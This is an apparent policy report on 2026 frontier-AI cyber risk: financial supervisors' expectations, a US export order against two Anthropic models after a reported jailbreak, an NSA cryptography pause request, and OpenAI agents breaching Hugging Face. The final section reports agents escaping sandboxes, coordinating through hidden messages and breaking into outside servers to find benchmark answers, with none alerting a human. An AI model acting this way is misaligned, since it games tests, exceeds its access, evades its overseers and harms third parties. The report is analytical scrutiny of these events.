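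Much of the evidence in the last column comes from APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026). The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) licenses financial services. In June and July they held nine roundtables with more than 380 organisations, then published the questions that participants thought boards should ask. According to the paper, a firm should treat it as a priority gap if its directors would be debating a key decision for the first time during an attack.

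APRA (2026) studied a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025 and found that many directors still lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management about AI and relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations and summaries. In ASIC's *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026), Commissioner Simone Constant asked firms to put the letter before their boards and wrote that governance "should not rely only on assurances". She wanted test results, audit findings, lessons from incidents and independent validation. By her standard, an industry group's statement that firms are "prepared" is worth little without such evidence.

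In May, the UK authorities asked firms to patch flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", with automation where appropriate. Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), warned in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that attackers could almost simultaneously hit institutions that rely on periodic scans and fixed patching schedules. A firm that can't patch a system at once can isolate it or restrict access to it in the meantime.

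None of the British, Canadian, Australian or ECB documents sets a deadline in hours or days. The closest equivalent that Crisanto and colleagues report is voluntary guidance from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a body of British authorities and financial firms. The group expects repair times to fall from weeks to days and in some cases hours. Each firm therefore has to decide what counts as fast enough, and may have to defend that decision after an attack.

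The FCA, Britain's conduct regulator, found in September that when firms use frontier models to look for their own security weaknesses, the bottleneck usually comes after discovery. Its *Frontier AI cyber resilience* summarises what firms had reported. The models produced long lists of possible flaws that specialists had to check, and even after the specialists had discarded a substantial share, the genuine ones strained the repair teams. Some firms had stopped ranking flaws one by one and were assessing the damage an attacker could do by combining them. A bank that buys access to a frontier model but has too few engineers to act on its findings has poor evidence of diligence, and may even have created a record of flaws that it knew about and left unfixed.

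APRA's review found that firms had weak control over suppliers. Some firms depended heavily on a single AI provider for several uses, and few had tested how they would replace it. Contracts often lacked specific rights to audit the provider or be told about incidents. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Claudia Buch (2026), the chair of its Supervisory Board, told chief executives that banks remain "fully accountable" for risks from technology services they outsource. DORA reinforces this by specifying terms that contracts with technology suppliers should contain, as Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* notes. A small bank may still have little influence over how quickly a global cloud company repairs its software.

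Buch also asked banks to assume that attackers will get through their outer defences, including through zero-day vulnerabilities. She suggested exercises that simulate scenarios including large numbers of very fast attacks, destructive attacks and the failure of a cloud service. Recovery is perhaps the fairest thing to demand of banks, because they can practise it without knowing which flaw an attacker will use.

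Supervisors are more cautious about defensive AI. The UK authorities said that firms should consider it, and Baker McKenzie advises firms to record why they chose to use it or not. OSFI warned that firms without it could fall behind attackers. But participants at the Australian roundtables reported that well-governed defensive AI was still scarce and could not make up for weak basic security.

### Which requests are binding

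The documents contain few new obligations. Their authors mostly explain how rules that already apply should work against faster attacks.

| Authority and date | What it issued | Existing rules or guidelines behind it |
|---|---|---|
| OSFI, April | A bulletin listing measures that institutions "can consider" | Guidelines on technology and cyber risk, operational resilience and third parties |
| APRA, 30 April | A letter with expectations for AI and a threat of enforcement | Prudential standards on operational risk and information security |
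| ASIC, 8 May | Twelve steps, described as "not new expectations" | General duties of licence holders |
| UK authorities, 15 May | A joint statement with no new expectations, according to its footnote | Operational resilience rules |
| New York Department of Financial Services, 21 May | Two letters on good practice | The state's cybersecurity regulation, known as Part 500 |
| ECB, 7 July | A request for an action plan by 31 October | DORA |
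| FCA, September | Findings and questions for firms, with no new rules, guidance or expectations | Operational resilience rules |

The ECB made the firmest request. Each large bank had to send its supervisory team a plan that set out concrete measures, the people and money assigned to them, and dates. Buch also told banks to promptly address relevant weaknesses found in earlier inspections. The ECB planned to compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

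The ECB sent its letter on the day the ESRB published a formal warning about frontier AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports that the European supervisory authorities, which oversee consistent regulation across the EU, supported the warning. They promised to clarify what they expect from firms, again within the existing rules.

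In New York it is harder to separate advice from obligation. The state's Department of Financial Services said its two letters were not new rules, but told firms to check whether their existing security programmes were still adequate, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026). Some of the practices in the letters may go "beyond the explicit minimum controls" in the regulation, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026). A third law firm's commentary, Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS issues dual guidance on heightened cybersecurity threats, frontier AI risks*, treats the letters as a preview of what examiners will look for. A firm may decline an optional practice, but an examiner could then ask how its compulsory programme is adequate without it.

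APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements at this stage, but the lawyers Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) argue in *APRA's AI letter* that its expectations go "materially beyond" the wording of its standards. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the standards are general enough for APRA to expect more under them without amending them. This lets a supervisor react within weeks to a model like Mythos Preview, but it also means that firms learn the details of their duty from a letter rather than from the standards.

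Firms can face penalties under general duties even without a rule about AI. An Australian court ordered the broker FIIG Securities to pay A$2.5 million for cybersecurity failures. *The clock is at a minute to midnight* (Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) explains that ASIC brought the case under the general obligations of licence holders. ASIC cites the judgment for the principle that a firm's management of cyber risk must be "demonstrably effective" and proportionate to its size, nature and complexity. Because of the word "demonstrably", a firm with good security but no records of it could struggle to defend itself.

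On 29 April OSFI emailed a purely advisory warning to the technology, security and risk chiefs of Canada's banks and insurers. The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* reports that OSFI named the model as a reason the time to fix flaws was shrinking.

### Proof from the possible victims

Supervisors have asked potential targets of attack to show diligence, while requiring almost nothing of the models' developers. According to the ESRB, effective protection would require AI companies, software makers, security firms, open-source maintainers, financial institutions and public authorities to act together. Of these groups, financial supervisors have the strongest powers over financial institutions.

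The practical case for concentrating on banks is that only banks can repair their own machines, and that restrictions on developers may not last. Crisanto and colleagues cite AISI's July estimate that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Once an open model catches up, anyone can run it without safeguards, whatever Anthropic or OpenAI decide. Banks will need stronger defences in any case, but firms told the FCA that they were short of time, and a delayed release would give them more. Whether a bank can strengthen its defences in time therefore depends partly on when a developer releases a model, and the bank has no say in that decision.

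OSFI acknowledges that frequent repairs can make outages more likely. The ESRB makes the same point with the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update disabled computers around the world in July 2024 and cost the 500 largest American companies alone an estimated $5 billion or more. A bank that installs updates without proper testing may cause the interruption it was trying to prevent. Financial rules require banks to test changes and assess their risks, which protects stability but slows urgent repairs.

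The ECB has made some allowance for this by postponing its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offering to consider changes to inspections case by case. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade body, had welcomed the prospect of relief in May in *Frontier AI* (2026), because it would free staff for urgent repairs. Crisanto and colleagues report that the Institute of International Finance, another industry group, goes further and wants people to accept more planned downtime as a sign of responsible security. The argument is sound, since a planned hour offline at night does less harm than an unplanned day offline, though banks have an obvious interest in milder treatment of outages. The supervisors do not specify in their documents how they would judge a bank that repaired a flaw quickly but broke its own payment service. The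 bank's best protection is probably a record, made at the time, of the risks it compared and the reason for its choice.

Small firms bear a disproportionate share of the cost. The ESRB explains that security software, specialist staff and dealings with regulators have a minimum cost regardless of a firm's size. In its mildest scenario, criminals with frontier models attack smaller banks, investment firms and crypto companies. Customers move their deposits from the smaller banks to larger ones, and the smaller banks face credit downgrades and higher borrowing costs. The financial system survives, but small institutions lose customers even though they may have done all they could afford to protect themselves.

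Supervisors say they apply their expectations in proportion to a firm's size and complexity. This limits small firms' compliance burden but not their danger of being attacked, because cheaper attacks make small targets more worthwhile. Cooperation may help more. After the Australian roundtables, some of the more advanced firms arranged workshops for others, and the FCA wrote up its findings particularly for small and medium-sized firms. However, Australian firms that want to share commercially sensitive information may need an exemption from competition law.

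### Are the existing rules enough?

In a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, Crisanto and colleagues argue that the existing framework is adequate if firms carry it out faster and more thoroughly, and they see no need for a separate set of cyber rules for AI. International standards already cover board responsibilities, the repair of flaws, suppliers, testing and recovery. Most attackers still use familiar methods, so the familiar defences work against them. Crisanto and colleagues would still add some measures for AI systems that act on their own, including records of what each system does, limits on its access, human approval for important actions and a reliable way to stop it.

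The ESRB is less confident, concluding that "no fully effective mitigation framework currently exists" for the rise in systemic cyber risk, although it expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Its objection is that a single firm can do only so much. Every bank might follow its procedures well and still be unable to fix a flaw in a shared cloud service, or to install an update before attackers learn to exploit the flaw it fixes.

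The two positions are partly compatible because Crisanto and colleagues mainly consider what supervisors should ask of each firm, while the ESRB considers whether the whole system would be safe if every firm complied. The evidence from actual attacks favours Crisanto and colleagues for now. Attackers have relied largely on old weaknesses, so applying ordinary rules faster would prevent many attacks.

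The ESRB has the better argument about zero-day vulnerabilities in software that many firms share. Pressing a bank to act faster achieves little until its supplier has written a patch, though a supervisor can fairly ask for proof that the bank has practised containing an attack and recovering from it. Whether the patch arrives before the attack depends on the software maker and on how much time the AI developer gives defenders before releasing the model.

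## The US export order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department's order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that favoured voluntary cooperation with AI companies over licensing.

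### What the June order had promised

The White House's executive order of 2 June treated the large number of newly found software flaws as a coordination problem. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse that would keep organisations from duplicating searches, verify reported flaws, decide which to repair first and help distribute patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could join voluntarily. The plan addressed the backlog of repairs that Project Glasswing had exposed.

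The order's voluntary scheme for new models also lets a developer ask whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model, and work with officials to choose which trusted partners get it first. Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, and Anthropic launched its models a week after the order, so it probably had no settled procedure to follow.

Leaving licensing out of the order was a deliberate concession. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, secured an order that avoided a licensing regime. But although nothing in "this section" of the order authorises mandatory licensing, officials can still use powers they hold under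 other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

CAISI, the federal testing centre within the Commerce Department, already had voluntary agreements with the main developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates those with Anthropic and OpenAI to August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may give it versions with weakened or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*. Testers can use these versions to measure what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed.

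Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together with its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. The think tank CEPA also reports that the US and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before release.

### Three weeks in June

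Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

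There are conflicting accounts of what happened next. An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos, and that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Sacks gave a similar account. As *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises it, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic did not mention either request in its statements of 12 and 30 June. It identified the model as Fable 5, which is more plausible than Mythos 5 because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to get past and only vetted partners could use it.

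The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Anthropic described this as an order to suspend foreign access. The company could still apply for permission, but the requirement took effect at once and covered hundreds of millions of potential users as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. That night the company disabled both models and left its older ones running.

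Anthropic technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations which, MeriTalk reports, operate and defend critical infrastructure. The less guarded model therefore returned first, to users the government trusted. Lutnick wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress", according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with an additional safeguard.

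Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and computing power for joint research. It committed to taking part in the clearinghouse as well. By the end of the month, the company had agreed to most of the cooperation that the order of 2 June had made optional, and to some that the order had not mentioned.

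### How export law reached an AI model

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. In such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something it could previously export without one. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation would need. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No previous letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

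The power to issue the order comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other is a regulation about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* explains that this regulation lets BIS require a licence where it sees an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use a product for military intelligence or divert it to that purpose. Because the regulation concerns military intelligence in those countries, it was an odd basis for cutting off a hospital in Canada or a bank in Britain.

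Export law can apply inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt. The rule exists because someone who has learned how a technology works can take that knowledge home. It applies only when the company "releases" technology or source code. Lawyers disagree about whether letting someone type a question into Fable 5 and read the answer counts as a release.

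Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control, and export law fits them unequally well.

| What the order might control | How well export law fits | Whom the control would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up | Well, since the weights are the technology itself | Foreign employees who handle them; ordinary users never receive them |
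| Dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack | Arguably, since "technology" includes information needed to develop or use controlled items | Foreign users who obtain such outputs |
| Any use of the running model | Poorly, since export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of US software | Every foreign user |

The letter named the models and did not single out any kind of output. Harvard Law Review argues that a user's access to the models is hard to describe as a release. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But programmers can also,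 with difficulty, reconstruct something like source code from compiled software, and the deemed-export rule still excludes compiled software.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible on its face, while the essay in the *Harvard Law Review* calls it novel and uncertain. Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it. The narrower argument about weights seems safer for the government than the wider one about use. But if Commerce had relied only on the argument about weights, the order would hardly have affected the public and might have locked out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

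Commerce gave Anthropic very little explanation. Lutnick cited the law on military intelligence but did not say what military-intelligence use the models made possible. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that these letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Those departments do review applications for export licences. More departments would therefore have reviewed a request from Anthropic to serve one foreign customer than had reviewed the order cutting off all of them.

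Four House members, two from each party, had already questioned this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked Lutnick whether his department had consulted and given public notice, as the 2018 law requires before officials list an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who could decide to restore access.

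### Was Anthropic careless?

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that people would eventually find even "universal" ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The attackers of 2025 and early 2026 had already talked earlier Claude models out of refusing. The government, which tested the safeguards before the launch, could also have foreseen a bypass. Since a bypass was nearly certain, the harder questions are how serious a bypass Anthropic should have prepared for and how well it prepared.

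Anthropic combined several imperfect barriers. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block harmful requests or answers. It set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as well, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, a practice some customers disliked. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these defences.

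In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had reached only the outer margin. The company gave the same task to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Sacks, by contrast, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

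The public evidence favours Anthropic's argument. If eight other models can do the same thing, an attacker gains almost nothing from the bypass. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* cites an outside researcher who reviewed the findings and judged them to be ordinary defensive work. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The government published no test of its own. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI carries out such assessments for the Commerce Department. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

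Anthropic's evidence has limits too. The company chose the comparison, reported CAISI's opinion in its own words and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its tests concern one technique, and officials were reasonably worried about future ones. A partner company had found a gap within three days of launch, despite the thousands of hours of testing, and an attacker might find a larger one. Anthropic could say only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June.

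The new safeguard is a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often than before. Anthropic built it in under three weeks, which suggests that the precaution was manageable, although nobody can train a classifier against a technique before learning of it. The classifier is also weak evidence about techniques that nobody has reported yet.

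The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the two sides had no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily others could learn it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. The scale would apply to the drafting companies' own models, so a government would want its own testers to do some of the scoring.

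### The government's case for speed

The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps for a few weeks. This is a better argument than the one about the bypass, because a government can restore access to a model at any time but can't recover secrets that a foreign intelligence service has copied. Trump's order of 2 June had given several agencies 30 days to start strengthening the defences of military, classified and civilian federal systems. That period ended on 2 July, two days after Commerce lifted the controls. The timing fits the official's explanation, but the negotiations with Anthropic explain it equally well.

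Officials may also have had information they could not share. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis says the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern. He warns against reading it as a deliberate attempt to cut off Europe, where there was already concern about dependence on American models.

Even so, export control was a strange tool for the purpose. It applies to foreigners, so American criminals could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The order worked as an emergency stop only because the company had no narrower way to comply. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, including allied governments that were using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although Anthropic said it had the same abilities. Graylin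 and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more generally that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI.

The choice of Anthropic as the target made people suspect retaliation. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and in March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated after the export order. These events don't prove that Commerce acted out of spite, but the department has published neither its evidence nor its criteria, so it has little with which to rebut the charge. Other observers thought Anthropic had invited the order. The security researcher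 Peter Girnus remarked that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Two days before the letter, its chief executive had called for mandatory testing. But Anthropic complained that it had received only spoken evidence of a narrow problem, and that no developer could release anything under the same standard.

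The order lasted 18 days, but it still gives the government leverage over developers. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. The law does not go that far, but a developer's lawyers would probably advise getting permission anyway.

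### The request to pause cryptography research

In December the press reported that the NSA had tried some weeks earlier to influence research rather than a release. In July Anthropic had published attacks on cryptography that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had also been privately telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption.

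VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that, according to the New York Times, the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The evidence for the request therefore comes from unnamed people.

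In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the government. They said they had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models and decided not to publish their methods. They announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

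Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, VandeHei reports. A pause would leave less to steal, but it would not stop Chinese researchers from finding the weaknesses themselves, and American defenders would know less about them. The best protection against both dangers is to replace the vulnerable encryption. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. This type of cryptography uses different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers.

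On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA wrote its detailed guidance mainly for classified and military networks and their contractors, so other organisations have less to go on. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, posted a single statement that named no algorithms, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" that people online filled with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from exposure. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government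 encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

A bank or hospital that has an official warning can't later plead ignorance, but it can't tell which of its systems to replace first. If an attacker broke one of them in 2027, a regulator would struggle to decide what the operator should have known, because the government had kept the relevant information secret.

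### Power and classified knowledge

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of how the government and the companies handled the encryption findings. In *Locked Down*, Leicht gives two examples from earlier in the year: the administration stopped Anthropic from widening access to Glasswing and told OpenAI to temporarily hold back its GPT-5.6 models.

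Leicht argues that such control tends to grow. Once the NSA sees each model first and has up to four weeks to study it, officials can delay a release by testing slowly, without issuing an order that someone could challenge. The assessments that decide which models are covered are classified, so outsiders can't check them. Intelligence agencies can then claim that only they know enough to judge the risk, and every new secret strengthens that claim. But Leicht also thinks the security risks are real and that governments will act on them whatever critics say.

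There is a good case for letting the NSA do some of this. It has tens of thousands of staff and contractors, including some of the world's best code-breakers, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency capable of testing the top models and handling an encryption emergency. Its people know which foreign services are active and which American systems are weakest, and publishing either would help an attacker. Security researchers also keep a flaw secret until it is fixed. But part of the NSA's job is breaking codes, so it may have its own uses for an unfixed flaw. Soghoian writes that many cryptographers distrust the agency for this kind of reason and that, as he understands it, the experts who know about the December findings are sworn to secrecy.

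These arguments justify hiding the details of a jailbreak or a broken cipher for as long as an attacker could use them, but not hiding which law officials rely on, what level of danger triggers a restriction, or how a company can get it lifted. Commerce could have published all of that in June without helping attackers. It could have given Congress the evidence at the classified roundtable that the four House members had offered to hold. Leicht similarly suggests keeping civilian bodies such as CAISI involved, protecting whistleblowers, building up independent evaluators whose expertise can rival the NSA's, and having Congress pass a law soon, before officials get used to managing without one.

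## OpenAI's agent breaches and the questions that followed

During the same summer that the Commerce Department worried about what outsiders might do with Anthropic's models, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, although no criminal or foreign state had told them to. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself over many steps. Governments became involved in two of the breaches, one of an Australian health data portal in June 2026 and one of the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic could blame the espionage campaign and the Mexican break-ins on users who had abused its product. OpenAI had no such user to blame for the Hugging Face breach, because it had set the task, chosen the safeguards and run the computers itself.

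### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the benchmark built on known software flaws, to measure how well several models could hack. To pass a task, a model had to use its exploit to retrieve a hidden answer. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, caused most of the trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

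OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks left messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might store answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

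Between 10 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. OpenAI let two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine part of the record. According to Representative Greg Casar's (2026) summary of their findings, roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through the message board, some 700 took part in the attack, and none alerted a human. Some agents described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in their written reasoning but continued, while others declined to join.

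The break-in did not even help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the correct answer, but they had read the benchmark's public code and wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring also checked how they had found it.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI, the company running the test, had noticed the attack. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity on their own network, where agents had gained full control of a research cluster. They connected this to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, informed the company, and told the public a day later.

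### Earlier signs inside OpenAI

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet and exchanged messages during training | An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was |
| 27 June | Set off an alert by scanning the research network | Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
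| 4 and 5 July | Overloaded the package service, after taking administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, closed the known routes and told the software's maker; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Found another way to the internet | OpenAI noticed on 19 July |

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the decision to continue testing "reckless". Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, points out that the evidence for this charge comes from OpenAI's own account. The events of late May are weaker evidence, because large companies often fail to pass an odd observation from one team to another. The events of 27 June and 5 July are harder to excuse. By then, security staff knew that agents in this test had taken over a system they were only supposed to download packages from. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew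 about and restarted the tests within two days, without the monitoring it already used elsewhere.

In OpenAI's defence, the agents escaped the second time through a flaw nobody had known about. But the agents had already found an unknown flaw in the same service in June, so it was reasonable to expect they might find another.

OpenAI published its summary and its technical report on 26 August. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says they "should have", which is much closer to an admission of carelessness.

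### What Congress asked

The first request came on 31 July, when the Republican chair of the House cybersecurity subcommittee and its senior Democrat wrote to OpenAI asking for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that the company had apparently failed to notice and stop the attack as it happened. On 10 August, Representative Casar and 28 other House members sent 23 questions (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

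The senators wrote on 9 September. Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, asked seven questions and wanted answers by 24 September. Hawley asked 16 and set a deadline of 1 October. He also demanded documents about the incident and OpenAI's internal policies, according to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Such letters do not legally compel an answer, but a congressional committee can follow one with a subpoena.

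Members of Congress framed the same breach differently but mostly wanted the same information. The House members wrote of serious implications for national security. Blumenthal accused OpenAI of making changes that could be "detrimental to public safety". Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, raised the possibility of agents hacking banks, utilities or other critical infrastructure (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He also asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue", which is a matter for the courts unless Congress legislates.

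| | What members of Congress asked | What OpenAI had said |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Had anyone warned the company? Had it expected models to cheat in this way? | Cheating on tests was a known problem, but staff had not understood what the early signs implied |
| Prevention | What safeguards did OpenAI's own policy require for these models, and were they in place? | The test lacked protections that customers' versions have |
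| Detection | Why did the attack go on for days? How did OpenAI miss thousands of messages on public websites? | Its monitors of models' reasoning were not running on these tests |
| Disclosure | How many similar incidents had there been, and whom did OpenAI tell? | It described the July breach in detail and later published other cases |
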